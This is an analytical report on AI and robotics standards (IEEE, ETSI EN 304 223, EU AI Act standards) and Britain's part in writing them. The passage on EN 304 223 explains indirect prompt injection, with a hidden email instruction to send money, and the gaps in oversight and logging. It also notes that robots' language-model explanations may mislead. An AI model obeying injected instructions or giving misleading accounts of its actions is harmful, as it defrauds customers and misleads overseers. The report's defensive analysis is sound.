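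Explanations can also make people trust a system too much. Winfield and colleagues cite research in which explanation tools made people over-confident in a model. The risk has probably grown since 2021, because a language model can now give any robot a fluent answer to "why did you just do that?", and that answer may have little to do with what caused the action. The draft's definition rules out such an answer, but an assessor who checks only that the robot responds would not detect it.

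### The British line from BS 8611

Some of the ideas in IEEE 7001 go back to earlier British documents. One of the *Principles of Robotics*, from the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, a public research funder, was that designers should not use a robot to deceive vulnerable users and that its "machine nature should be transparent". Winfield and colleagues call these principles the first national-level policy on AI. In 2016, BSI published BS 8611, a guide to the ethical design of robots. It gives designers a method for ethical risk assessment, in which they look for harms such as deception much as a safety engineer looks for sharp edges.

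The toy bear shows how BS 8611 fits with the IEEE standard. The bear has cameras for eyes and a chatbot for conversation. An ethical risk assessment found that children could trip over it, become addicted to it or come to believe it cared for them, and that hackers could break into it. It also found that the bear kept no log, which would make accidents almost impossible to investigate. The assessment recommended an event recorder, and with one fitted the bear scores level 2 for accident investigators under the IEEE standard.

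Under the draft, makers need an ethical risk assessment to reach level 2 for lawyers and expert witnesses, and Winfield and colleagues recommend one for deciding which levels a product needs in every group. They name the British guide BS 8611 as one way to do the assessment, but a manufacturer could use another method. Britain therefore passed on an approach, and perhaps a market for its guide, more than binding text. The design change is also hypothetical, since nobody makes the bear.

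### IEEE 7009: failing safely

A fail-safe system moves into a state that limits harm when something goes wrong. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a drone for inspecting underground mines, where there is no GPS and the signal may drop out. If it does, the drone has to retrace its path and land by itself. If the drone hits something on the way, it could in the worst case start a fire or cause an explosion.

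IEEE 7009 is meant to help people design autonomous systems that fail safely. It provides "a practical, technical baseline" of methods and tools for fail-safe mechanisms, according to IEEE SA's *IEEE Standard for Fail-Safe Design of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems* (2024). Ken Wallace, who chairs the working group, describes it as a framework of requirements. It covers autonomous systems in general, so designers still have to work out what a safe state is for their own machine. Landing, for example, is a good response for a drone in a mine but not for one over a motorway.

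IEEE authorised the project in June 2017, and IEEE's project form (2017) gave it until the end of 2021. The ballot ran from November 2023 to March 2024, and IEEE published the standard that July, seven years after authorising the project.

The project's stated aim seems to have shrunk in that time. StandICT.eu, a European site on technology standards, gives a scope for the project that includes a sentence about testing systems and grading how safely they fail, from weak to strong. IEEE's abstract for the published standard omits that sentence but keeps those on either side almost word for word. A scale would have let a mine operator compare how safely two drones fail. The working group may have had good reason to drop it from the description, since there is no agreed unit for measuring this.

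The working group was unusually open about its reading and released a list of 505 sources, 72 per cent of which are systematic reviews. The list also covers work on a follow-on standard. In his introduction to the list, Wallace warns readers not to assume that any particular source influenced the text.

There is little evidence that anyone uses the standard. IEEE gives it away, so the price can't be what puts companies off. Farrell and colleagues cite the standard and its follow-on project in their June 2026 report. But Farrell and Luckcuck had already helped write a paper with Wallace on the standard's development, *Evolution of the IEEE P7009 Standard* (2022), and a citation from people so close to the project is weak evidence that it has reached anyone else. The 2022 paper gives two example uses, one in a heavily regulated sector and one in a lightly regulated one, but it came out two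 years before the standard was finished.

The follow-on project, which IEEE authorised in November 2024, deals with machines already in operation. IEEE SA's *Standard for Safety Management of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems* describes its subject as interventions when a system behaves anomalously. The project could be more useful than IEEE 7009, because operators have to deal with failures that designers did not foresee.

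### A certificate for AI ethics

IEEE also sells certification under the name CertifAIEd. A company and IEEE's assessors agree on the scope, work out the product's ethical risks and choose the relevant criteria. The assessors then examine the evidence, and a product that passes can carry the mark. The criteria cover transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy, according to IEEE SA's *IEEE CertifAIEd™*. Physical safety is not a separate heading, so a buyer would learn little from the mark about whether a delivery robot stops for cyclists.

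The best-known customer is the City of Vienna, which IEEE describes as the first city to earn the mark. IEEE also says that MISSION KI, Germany's national AI initiative, used a joint specification for assessing trustworthy AI when it developed its own quality and testing standards (Silicon Canals, *IEEE Standards Association Announces Joint Specification V1.0*). That is a middle power using an IEEE-backed text, though not one from the 7000 series.

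Companies now have a cheaper option than full certification. A licensed assessor can review a product and let it carry an "assessed with IEEE CertifAIEd" logo. The company pays $499 a year for the listing, and a later upgrade to full certification costs $2,999. IEEE SA's *What is the IEEE CertifAIEd Assessment Licensing & Product Registry Program* states that these reviews do not meet the requirements for certification, but a customer who sees only the logo may not realise that.

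### Autonomy in defence

IEEE's defence work has so far produced guidance, not a standard. In October 2024 it published *A Framework for Human Decision-Making*, a white paper on autonomous and intelligent systems in military use. The framework covers a system's whole life and helps readers identify the technical questions they must settle to meet legal requirements and to determine who is responsible. A supplier could use it to organise a design review, but it includes no pass-or-fail test for weapons.

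Ingvild Bode, a European, co-chaired the research group behind this work. Her biography in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* lists research grants from the European Research Council and a Danish public fund. This is much the same route Britain took with IEEE 7001, with public money supporting a researcher who then takes a leading role in an IEEE group.

Governments and arms companies appear more openly at IEEE's defence conferences. The agenda for a 2025 symposium, published by IEEE IDEaS, lists speakers from Canada's defence department, the US Navy, Ukraine's army and the European Defence Agency, and from the contractors Collins Aerospace and Thales. Several talks were about NATO's work on autonomy. The officials were sharing information, and their attendance is not evidence that they support an IEEE standard.

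### Is IEEE worth the effort?

IEEE's advantage was that it started early, though people often recommend it for its supposed speed. It authorised IEEE 7009 ten months before ISO and IEC's AI committee first met. The standard took seven years, while ISO and IEC took just over three to get ISO/IEC 42001 from an approved project plan to publication. Winfield's *Ethical standards in Robotics and AI* counts 14 IEEE working groups on what he calls human standards, covering subjects such as children's data, employers' data and ethically driven robots.

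A better argument for working through the IEEE is that a robotics researcher with a good idea can take it straight to a working group, without first winning over a national committee. This suits Britain, which has many such researchers and funds them publicly, better than it suits a country whose experts work for companies that see no reason to lend staff to a voluntary project.

Even in the certification programme, participation is uneven across countries. The register in IEEE SA's *IEEE CertifAIEd™ Professional Certification* lists far more people in the United States than anywhere else. It lists at least 15 in Britain, 14 in South Korea, 12 in Canada and three in Singapore, but none in Japan. The people listed paid for a course and an exam, so the register is only a rough guide to who writes the standards.

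The main weakness of IEEE's standards is their legal position. Companies that follow certain standards are presumed to comply with EU law, but the European Commission requests those standards from three European bodies, and IEEE isn't one of them. It is also debatable whether an IEEE standard counts as international under the WTO's rules, since IEEE is open to people everywhere but has no national members. A manufacturer that ignores IEEE 7001 therefore risks little unless a customer asks for compliance.

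IEEE's rules offer a way round this by encouraging other standards bodies to adopt its texts under a formal agreement. ISO and IEC adopted IEEE 7000, on handling ethical concerns during system design, in 2022. This may be Britain's best reason to keep sending people to IEEE. British experts can work out a method there without other countries' votes, which they will need only when they take the finished text to ISO.

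## From a British security code to a European standard for AI

British experts contributed methods and ran working groups at ISO and IEEE. At ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, the British government supplied almost all the text of EN 304 223, which sets baseline cyber security requirements for AI systems. Most of the wording comes directly from a voluntary British code. ETSI adopted the standard on 8 December 2025, just over ten months after the code came out.

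### How the code became a standard

The work began at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which published guidelines for secure AI development in November 2023. Nineteen international partners endorsed them, and techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* credits them jointly to the NCSC and its American counterpart, CISA. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology then proposed a code of practice and asked for views between May and August 2024. Four-fifths of respondents supported the plan, though people who answer a consultation on AI security probably favour such a code more than most developers do.

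The UK government published its *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) on 31 January 2025. The Code uses "shall" and "should" as standards bodies do, because the government planned to submit it to ETSI. The government's companion web page, *AI cyber security code of practice* (2025), gave the number of the ETSI specification that the Code would become. In a press release, the UK government (2025) promised to update the Code afterwards to match ETSI's version.

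Any four ETSI members can propose a standard, and if the relevant committee agrees, it drafts the text. Cadzow, who chairs the committee that produced the resulting specification, describes it in *Polish presidency AI workshop* as based on the British consultation. ETSI published it in April 2025, less than three months after the Code. This stage can go quickly because a technical specification needs only the committee's approval, as ETSI's *Standards making process* explains.

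A European standard also needs the approval of national standards bodies, which have about 90 days to consult at home and vote. According to the published standard, ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2025), this vote ran from 8 September to 8 December 2025. ETSI adopted the text on the day voting closed. The draft apparently passed without technical changes, since these would have required a second vote and the standard's history lists only one.

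Britain could not have forced the text through. The directives that ETSI (2026) reissued in September give Britain 29 votes, the same as France, Germany and Italy, while Iceland has three. A draft needs 71 per cent of the votes cast, but only votes from countries in the EU and the European Free Trade Association (EFTA) count towards its approval. Britain's vote determines only whether Britain has to adopt the standard.

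The EU and EFTA countries on ETSI's list have a total of 343 votes. If all of them vote, a draft needs 244 in favour, so 100 against will block it. France, Germany and Italy have 87 together, so they would need another country, such as the Netherlands with 13, to block a draft.

Britain has even less say over standards that the European Commission requests to support EU law. According to ETSI's *NSOs Guide* (2023), only national bodies from the European Economic Area vote on those, which excludes BSI. EN 304 223 came from ETSI's members, not from a Commission request, so BSI could vote on it.

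### What changed between versions

The standard keeps the Code's 13 principles in the same order and nearly all of its provisions word for word. ETSI changed "UK consumers" to "consumers" and added notes on which companies might count as providers or deployers under the EU's AI Act. It left out the Code's table of examples, which listed companies that only resell AI models as probably out of scope. One of the standard's tables still refers to "the voluntary Code", apparently an oversight in converting the text.

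A change in the definitions matters more for autonomous systems. The Code's glossary says that AI systems can operate with varying levels of autonomy. ETSI instead defines an AI system by its outputs and the objectives people give it, and leaves autonomy out.

ETSI's *A world first* (2026) credits many other contributors, including industry, academics, foreign governments and experts from ISO, IEC and the ITU. Their contributions changed the wording little after January 2025. They may have had more influence earlier, since hundreds of organisations and government departments in more than 20 countries commented on the British documents. Even so, Britain's authorship is much clearer here than in any of the ISO or IEEE standards on AI.

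National adoption followed almost automatically. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse the standard and withdraw any conflicting standards of their own. In a May 2026 article, ETSI named contributors and predicted lower compliance costs, but it did not name a company that had adopted the standard.

### What the standard requires

Suppose a retailer builds an AI agent that reads customers' emails, looks up their orders and pays refunds. At the design stage, the retailer must document what the agent is for, assess the security risks and train its staff to recognise them. During development, it must keep an inventory of its models and data, record where any public training data came from and publish a policy on how outsiders can report weaknesses. It must also test the agent's security before release.

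Once the agent is in use, the retailer must tell customers how it uses their data, provide security updates where possible and keep logs. When it retires the agent, it must securely delete the relevant data and configuration details. Most of these requirements concern the retailer's processes, as in ISO/IEC 42001, but the standard also includes some specific technical measures. For example, developers who share parts of a model must publish cryptographic hashes, digital fingerprints that let recipients check whether anyone has tampered with those parts.

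Of the standard's 72 numbered provisions, 49 include at least one requirement and 23 contain only recommendations. Those 23 include four of the five provisions on human responsibility and three of the four on monitoring, the areas that matter most when a system acts on its own.

The provision on permissions is a requirement, and probably the most valuable one for trustworthy autonomy. If an AI system interacts with other systems, developers and operators must give it only the permissions it needs to function, and must assess the risks of granting them. The refund agent could refund an existing order, but it could not open the payroll or change a customer's bank details. This limits the damage if a criminal takes over the agent or the agent misreads an email. But the retailer decides what the agent's function is, and can grant broad permissions by defining it broadly.

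The standard recommends that designers make human oversight possible, but requires oversight only where a company relies on it to control a risk. If the retailer's risk assessment relies on a clerk approving refunds above £500, the retailer has to build that approval step and verify that it works. If the assessment doesn't include a clerk's approval, the agent can pay larger refunds unsupervised without breaching the oversight provisions.

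The logging rules have a similar gap. The retailer must record what the agent and its users do, but checking the logs for signs of trouble is only recommended. An agent could refund the same order 40 times, and although the logs would show every refund, the retailer might not notice until its accounts department raised the problem.

One of the best-known attacks on agents is indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the system will read. An email to the retailer might contain invisible text telling the agent to send £300 to a stranger. The standard lists this attack in its introduction, but none of its provisions mentions it. The provisions require systems to withstand adversarial attacks in general but set no limit on how often an attack may succeed. A companion specification, TS 104 216, gives guidance on assessing whether a system conforms.

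EN 304 223 is about security, so it barely addresses agents that make bad decisions when nobody is attacking them. It sets no limits on physical behaviour, such as how close a delivery robot may come to a pedestrian. It is not meant for academics whose systems will not be deployed. ETSI (2026) announced in January that a separate report will deal with deepfakes, misinformation and copyright. The standard also lets operators weigh the cost of a safeguard against their own tolerance for risk, so two companies facing the same threat could have very different protection and both comply.

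### The Digital Standards Strategy

The British government uses EN 304 223 as the main example in its digital standards strategy, published on 17 June 2026. It says its part in the standard reinforces British leadership in AI, cyber security and standards development. That claim is about who wrote the standard, and the strategy gives no evidence that anyone has made an AI system more secure as a result.

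The strategy has four objectives: economic value from new technology, an open and effective standards system, standards that reflect British values and security needs, and international leadership with like-minded partners. It lists 16 actions, six of them under "growth and innovation". These include training experts, drawing companies and universities into standards work, and increasing the number of British patents that other firms must license to follow a standard.

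Six more actions concern leadership and collaboration. The government wants British people in senior posts at bodies such as ETSI and the ITU, and a coalition that extends beyond traditional allies to "middle ground and developing countries". Three actions cover national interests and values, and the last commits the government to an annual public report on progress. The first report would be due around June 2027.

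Safety appears in the strategy's general arguments, but the word is in none of the 16 actions. The closest any action comes is a promise to monitor risks to national security and societal values. The omission is unsurprising, because the strategy came out of the government's industrial policy. But the actions have no numerical targets, and an annual report on them could describe training schemes and committee posts without examining whether any standard reduced harm.

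The strategy's other main technical example is GSM, the European mobile phone standard. GSM was an interface standard, so phones had to follow it to connect to the network. A company can sell an AI agent without following EN 304 223, so GSM's success is a poor guide to how far the new standard will spread.

### Do standards explain 23 per cent of British growth?

The UK government's economic case in the strategy starts with a 2022 report by the Centre for Economics and Business Research (Cebr), a consultancy, suggesting that standards account for around 23 per cent of UK GDP growth since 2000. BSI, which published the report, sells standards. That is a reason to look at how economists arrive at such numbers, though it doesn't make the figure wrong.

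An earlier Cebr study for BSI, published in 2015, attributed about 28 per cent of British growth between 1921 and 2013 to standards. Cebr used a common method. It estimated statistically how output rises with the number of standards in force, after allowing for investment in things like machinery, and then multiplied that estimate by the growth in the number of standards.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a 1 per cent increase in the stock of standards goes with a 0.1 per cent increase in output, and that the stock grows by 3.5 per cent a year. Standards then account for 0.35 percentage points of annual growth, which is 23 per cent of the total if the economy grows by 1.5 per cent a year. If economic growth slows to 1 per cent while the stock of standards keeps growing at the same rate, their share rises to 35 per cent, even though they contribute no more than before.

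The bigger problem is that growth probably causes some of the increase in standards, since growing industries write more of them. New technology and trade can also increase both. A simple count also gives the shipping container standard the same weight as one that nobody reads.

The 23 per cent figure is best read as a correlation. Standards probably contributed something to British growth, given what the shipping container did for trade, but the true effect could be much smaller. The figure also covers standards of every kind, from building materials to food, so it can't show that digital standards are worth the money, let alone a new one on AI security.

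### The precedent: passwords on cameras and routers

An earlier British code took the same route through ETSI and is a better guide to the prospects of EN 304 223. In 2016, malware called Mirai took over hundreds of thousands of cameras, routers and other connected devices, largely by trying about 60 common factory usernames and passwords. The British government responded in October 2018 with a voluntary code of 13 guidelines for consumer devices. The first three were for manufacturers to stop using default passwords, give people a way to report security flaws, and keep software up to date.

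| Step | Connected devices | AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| British code | October 2018 | January 2025 |
| ETSI technical specification | February 2019 | April 2025 |
| European standard | EN 303 645, June 2020 | EN 304 223, December 2025 |
| British law enforcing part of it | April 2024 | None so far |

Singapore drew on EN 303 645 for a cybersecurity labelling scheme that opened in October 2020. The scheme has four levels. At the lowest, manufacturers declare that they meet basic requirements, such as having no shared default passwords. At the highest, a laboratory tries to break into the device. Singapore made the lowest level compulsory for home Wi-Fi routers in 2021, and Finland and Germany later agreed to recognise its labels. Manufacturers in Asia therefore had a commercial reason to follow a standard that began as a British government code.

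Britain's Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022 took effect for connected products on 29 April 2024 and makes only a small part of the standard compulsory. Passwords must be unique to each device or chosen by the user. Manufacturers must publish a contact point for reporting security flaws and state how long they will provide security updates. The law doesn't set a minimum period, so a manufacturer can comply by stating a very short one. Fines can reach £10 million or 4 per cent of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

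The regulations under the Act also refer to EN 303 645. A manufacturer that meets the relevant provisions of the standard counts as having met the matching legal requirement. This gave the standard legal effect in Britain nearly four years after its publication.

### Did devices become more secure?

The IoT Security Foundation, an industry body, has repeatedly checked whether more than 300 makers of consumer devices publish a policy for reporting security flaws. About one in ten did in 2018, and just over a quarter did in 2022. This is a substantial improvement for a period when the British requirements were still voluntary. But nearly three-quarters of the companies had not taken this cheap and simple step four years after the code was published, which is a good argument for the law.

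It is unclear how much of the improvement was due to the British code. California, for example, required better security for connected devices from January 2020, including an end to shared default passwords, and many manufacturers sell in both markets. The survey also has no comparison group that was free of such pressures. Posting a reporting policy on a website helps only if someone at the company reads the reports and fixes the flaws.

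The password rule is better evidence of leverage because it requires a change to the product itself. A manufacturer that once gave every camera the same password has to alter its software or production line before it can legally sell new ones in Britain, and may then find it simpler to make the same change everywhere. The rule's effect on hacking is harder to establish, since old cameras can stay in use for years and attackers can switch to other weaknesses.

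### The legal force behind the AI standard

EN 304 223 has no comparable backing. In Britain, both the Code and the standard are voluntary. The ministerial statement on the Code, published by UK Parliament, mentioned plans to legislate for the developers of the most powerful AI systems, but not for the ordinary businesses that the Code addresses.

Britain was able to propose the text of EN 304 223 and vote on it through ETSI, but that route gave the standard no legal force in the EU. Following a standard creates a presumption of compliance with EU law only if the Commission has requested the standard and then cited it in the Official Journal. The Commission did not request EN 304 223, and the Estonian standards body's catalogue entry, EVS's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2025), lists "None" under related directives or regulations. ETSI says the standard can support the cyber security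 provisions of the AI Act and has published a comparison of the two, but a company can't rely on that comparison as a legal defence.

The device standard, EN 303 645, ran into a similar limit. When the EU introduced compulsory cyber security rules for internet-connected radio equipment in August 2025, it cited a new European series of standards, EN 18031, instead. Britain's earlier text may have influenced the engineers who wrote the new series, but manufacturers had to work to EN 18031.

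Buyers could give EN 304 223 some force without a new law. The standard recommends that companies check whether their outside AI suppliers follow it. The British government, a large bank or a large hospital group could require suppliers to follow it in their contracts.

Britain could also pass an AI law modelled on the one for devices, but that law took five and a half years to go from code to enforcement. At that pace, the AI law would be enforced from mid-2030. Parliament would also have to choose provisions that an inspector can check. Anyone can buy a camera and see whether it has a shared password, or look for a company's reporting policy online. Checking whether an AI agent has more permissions than it needs requires access to the company's systems and an understanding of what the agent does there. A law limited to the easy checks would leave out the provision that does most to limit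 what an autonomous system can do.

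## European standards for the AI Act, and Britain's part in writing them

Unlike EN 304 223, the AI standards that CEN and CENELEC write at the European Commission's request can give companies a presumption of compliance with EU law. CENELEC handles electrical standards and CEN most of the rest, and the members of both are Europe's national standards bodies. Britain had no part in passing the EU's AI Act, but BSI stayed in both organisations after Brexit, so British experts help write the standards that fill in the Act's detail.

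### How following a standard comes to count as obeying the law

Since 1985, EU product laws have stated "essential requirements" and left the technical detail to standards. A law can require that toys not catch fire easily, and a standard then describes the flame test. The AI Act, in force since August 2024, uses this method for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, policing and critical infrastructure. Makers of these systems must manage risks, govern their data, keep logs, allow human oversight and make the systems accurate and secure.

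The European Commission described the procedure in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The Commission sends the standards bodies a formal request. For AI, experts then draft the text in JTC 21, a joint committee that CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021. The draft goes to a public enquiry through the national bodies and normally to a final vote. The Commission checks the finished standard against the law and, if satisfied, cites it in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette. It is then a harmonised standard with legal effect, so authorities presume that anyone who follows it meets the legal requirements it covers.

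Article 9 of the Act requires a company that sells software for sorting job applications to reduce risks to an "acceptable" level, but doesn't specify how many good applicants the software may wrongly reject. If there is a harmonised standard, the company can follow its steps instead of devising its own method and defending it to a regulator. It may still use another method, but then it loses the presumption of conformity. *Bias baked in* (2025), a report by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, points out that the makers of most high-risk systems do the checking themselves. The wording of the standard therefore matters a great deal, since there may be no outside certifier to look beyond it.

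Under the Commission's checklist for finished standards, the wording should leave no room for arbitrary choices, and other people should be able to repeat the tests. Requirements should concern the product's design and properties, not the maker's competence or resources. In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all the AI drafts against this checklist and found problems with their scope, their level of detail and how they fitted together.

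If a standard falls short, the Commission can refuse to cite it and write its own "common specifications". Member states and the European Parliament can also object to a standard after the Commission has cited it.

### What BSI can and can't do

The UK government lists BSI as Britain's member of CEN and CENELEC, but its digital standards strategy does not specify BSI's voting rights there. At ETSI, BSI has no vote on standards that the Commission requests. In 2022 the EU changed its standardisation regulation to reserve the main decisions on such standards, at all three organisations, for national bodies that fall under the regulation. So BSI can nominate experts, comment on drafts and argue its case in meetings, but its vote probably cannot decide whether an AI Act standard passes.

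This matters less in the working groups, where experts represent themselves or their employers rather than their countries. A British convenor, James Davenport of the University of Bath, leads JTC 21's working group 3, which drafts standards for Article 10 of the Act, on data. His slides, *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act*, outline a draft on bias. It covers ways to assess and reduce bias in a dataset, both in the raw data and in the labels that people add.

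Davenport wrote "help welcomed" next to the clause on measures of bias. He also asked researchers to get their national standards bodies to nominate them, because the group needed more input on how to govern datasets. A convenor who is short of contributors has a lot of say over who joins and what they work on first. But being convenor doesn't supply the method for measuring bias that engineers would need from the bias clause.

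Outsiders can compare EN 304 223 with the British code line by line. Davenport's post is good evidence that Britain has influence in JTC 21, but CEN and CENELEC keep their working documents internal, so outsiders can't tell which sentences British experts wrote.

The rules also require members to give a finished European standard the status of a national one, according to the cover page of CEN-CENELEC's draft standard *AI Risk Management* (2026). BSI will therefore normally publish British editions of standards that support the AI Act, even though the Act has no force in Britain. British exporters will need them, since the Act applies to anyone who sells a high-risk system in the EU.

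### Why the EU did not accept ISO/IEC 42001

Article 17 of the Act requires makers of high-risk systems to have a quality-management system. An expert who served on both committees told Corporate Europe Observatory anonymously that American technology companies pushed hard for JTC 21 to use ISO/IEC 42001 for this.

The Commission ruled it out because risk in ISO/IEC 42001 is mainly risk to the organisation, while risk in the Act is risk to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. If the recruitment company found that its software unfairly rejected older applicants, an organisational view of risk would let it weigh the chance of a lawsuit against the cost of retraining the model. The Act is concerned with the harm to the applicants, which ISO/IEC 42001 requires companies to assess but does not limit.

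Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired JTC 21, gave another reason: ISO/IEC 42001 is about an organisation and its processes, while the Act is about products. The committee eventually agreed to go through the international text line by line, keep what fitted and change the rest. Corporate Europe Observatory reports that the dispute delayed the start of the work by more than a year.

The result was EN 18286. Smith, in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, calls it a "home-grown European Standard" and explains that "quality" here means compliance. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes a framework for governance, documentation and control throughout a system's life, for organisations in any sector. It also says the standard "changes everything", which is a considerable exaggeration, because EN 18286 is a management-system standard, as Article 17 requires, and supports a presumption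 of compliance with that article only. The recruitment company could follow all of it and still have to show by other means that its data were sound and its software accurate.

### One standard cited, the rest in draft

EN 18286 is the only AI Act standard with legal effect so far. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026 and the Commission's citation took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The other main texts are drafts, which carry the prefix "prEN".

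| Standard | Subject | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | In the Official Journal since October 2026 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Sent to public enquiry in May 2026 |
| prEN 18282 | Cyber security | Sent to enquiry on 7 May 2026; publication forecast for January 2027 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Sent to enquiry on 28 May 2026; publication forecast for May 2027 |
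| Working group 3's texts | Data and bias | In development |

The dates for cyber security and logging come from iTeh Standards' catalogue entries *prEN 18282* and *prEN 18229-1*, which also show when each draft should have reached its enquiry. The cyber security draft was more than eight months late and the logging draft more than 15 months late.

Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, lists 18 published JTC 21 documents and 35 in development. The 18 are a poor measure of progress on the Act because they include technical reports and a standard on the competence of professional AI ethicists.

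### How late standards moved the law

The Commission first requested the standards in May 2023, before the Act was final, with a deadline of April 2025, which CEN and CENELEC missed. A revised request in June 2025 gave them until August. The European Parliament's research note *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) records that they missed that deadline too.

In October 2025, the two bodies adopted emergency measures. They could publish a draft without the usual final vote if it did well in its public enquiry. They also postponed new projects unrelated to the Commission's request. According to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), they told JTC 21 to have small groups of already active experts finish the drafts.

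These measures save time but disadvantage people outside the drafting groups. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that when a draft skips the final vote, the committee deals with comments from the enquiry in the next version of the standard. A good British objection could therefore have no effect on the first version that companies have to work with. This is a serious loss for Britain, whose influence depends more on comments than on votes. Later drafts could still skip the final vote, although EN 18286 apparently didn't, since iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* lists a formal approval vote for it that closed on 11 June 2026.

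By then, EU legislators had decided to change the dates in the Act. The amending law is the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to the regulation, the burden on companies was heavier than expected partly because standards were late and partly because national governments were slow to set up supervisors and conformity assessment.

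| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone, such as recruitment software | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Built into regulated products, such as machinery | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that legislators wanted companies to have standards, common specifications and guidelines before the duties began. Delaying the duties until then is fair to companies, but it gives anyone who dislikes the Act a reason to draft standards slowly. Some of Corporate Europe Observatory's interviewees suspected large technology companies of doing this on purpose. They offered no proof, and the work could easily run late without sabotage because the committee has to turn fundamental rights into engineering requirements for the first time.

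The new timetable is still tight. EN 18286 took three months from adoption to citation. If the logging standard appears on its forecast date and takes as long to be cited, companies will have about three months to put it into practice before the rules for stand-alone systems apply.

### Who sits in JTC 21

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of JTC 21's experts, and their code of conduct forbids participants from revealing each other's identity or affiliation without consent. So Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn and other public sources, and found 143 people who appeared to belong to the committee.

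Of these, 54 worked for corporations and 24 for consultancies, together 55 per cent. Academics and think-tank staff made up 16 per cent and civil society 9 per cent. More than half of the corporate experts came from European firms and nearly a quarter from American ones. Microsoft, IBM and Huawei had four each.

The Commission puts the number of experts at more than 200, so the sample missed at least 57 people. In the unlikely case that none of them worked for industry, the share of corporations and consultancies would drop to 39 per cent or less.

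The official reply relies on a different count, from a questionnaire that JTC 21's own group on inclusiveness sent to the experts in March 2025. According to the Commission, civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" make up more than half of the committee. In January 2025, the Commission had accepted in written answers to Corporate Europe Observatory that industry was in the majority.

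Consultants may explain much of the difference. Without the 24 consultants, the corporate share in Corporate Europe Observatory's sample is 38 per cent, and a consultant who fills in a questionnaire may well tick "independent". The group counts consultants with industry because its sources suggested that large companies pay some of them to speak in countries where the companies have no office. Consultants don't have to name their clients in public, so neither count can establish the true corporate share.

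CEN and CENELEC's reply, which the Commission attached to its letter, does not address the numbers. It cites the rules that keep working documents inside the organisations, and lists steps beyond their usual practice to inform the public, such as a website and a newsletter with about 500 subscribers.

Head counts are also a poor guide to who writes the standards. An officer on one national AI committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about 20 people there kept track of the work and at most five wrote standards. Another expert recalled seeing people from seven countries make much the same point, then realising that they all had the same line manager. BSI's AI committee, which feeds British views into JTC 21, had 89 members. More than half came from industry and two from civil society. A "British position" in JTC 21 may therefore owe quite a lot to Amazon, Google or Microsoft, which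 all sit on the committee.

Groups representing smaller interests hold some important posts. Small Business Standards, an EU-funded association, convenes the working group on quality management, risk management and conformity assessment. The trade union confederation leads the inclusiveness group.

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman that the Commission tolerated too much secrecy. The EU's Court of Justice has treated harmonised standards as part of EU law and ruled in 2024 that the public may see them. The Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* notes that the court did not decide whether the public may also see minutes and lists of participants. The Commission argues that the ruling does not extend to these, because a draft has no legal effect. On 25 November 2026, the Ombudsman found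 no maladministration but suggested ways for the Commission to press the standards bodies to be more open (*How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026).

Karen Yeung and a colleague, Shaw, argue for a bigger change, in which the Commission would take charge of politically contested standards by issuing common specifications, according to the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*. This would make a public body answerable for choices about rights, which is a strong point in its favour. It would also move the drafting out of the committee where Britain has a seat.

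### China's claim about ISO/IEC 5259-4

ISO/IEC 5259-4, the Chinese-led standard on data quality, has no legal effect under the AI Act because the Commission has cited only EN 18286. According to 付, Fan Kefeng claims only that European bodies took up ISO/IEC 5259-4 as a technical reference, which could be true.

According to iTeh Standards' *CEN/CLC/JTC 21*, JTC 21's scope includes considering whether to adopt relevant standards from ISO and IEC's AI committee. Corporate Europe Observatory found that more than a third of JTC 21's drafts closely resembled ISO and IEC texts. European experts may well have borrowed from ISO/IEC 5259-4, but a company that follows the ISO/IEC standard gets no presumption that its data meet Article 10. To get that presumption, it needs to follow a standard of the kind that Davenport's group is drafting.

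### General-purpose models and the Commission's powers

The high-risk standards do not cover general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini. The Act has separate rules for these models, and by October 2026 the Commission had not requested any standards to support those rules. It points developers to a voluntary code of practice instead. The European Parliament notes that following the code can help a company show that it complies, but only following a harmonised standard creates a presumption of compliance.

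The code's safety commitments apply to models that pose "systemic" risks, and one covers who inside the company is responsible for managing those risks. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four roles that developers must define and assign: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. Developers must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. The computing power is useful because a safety team can't test much without it. Like a management-system standard, the commitment governs how the company organises itself but doesn't limit what a model may do.

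BSI had no formal role in writing the code. Independent experts, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, chaired the drafting, and model developers had their own workshops with the chairs. Nearly 1,000 organisations and individuals expressed interest in taking part, but there were no national delegations like those in JTC 21.

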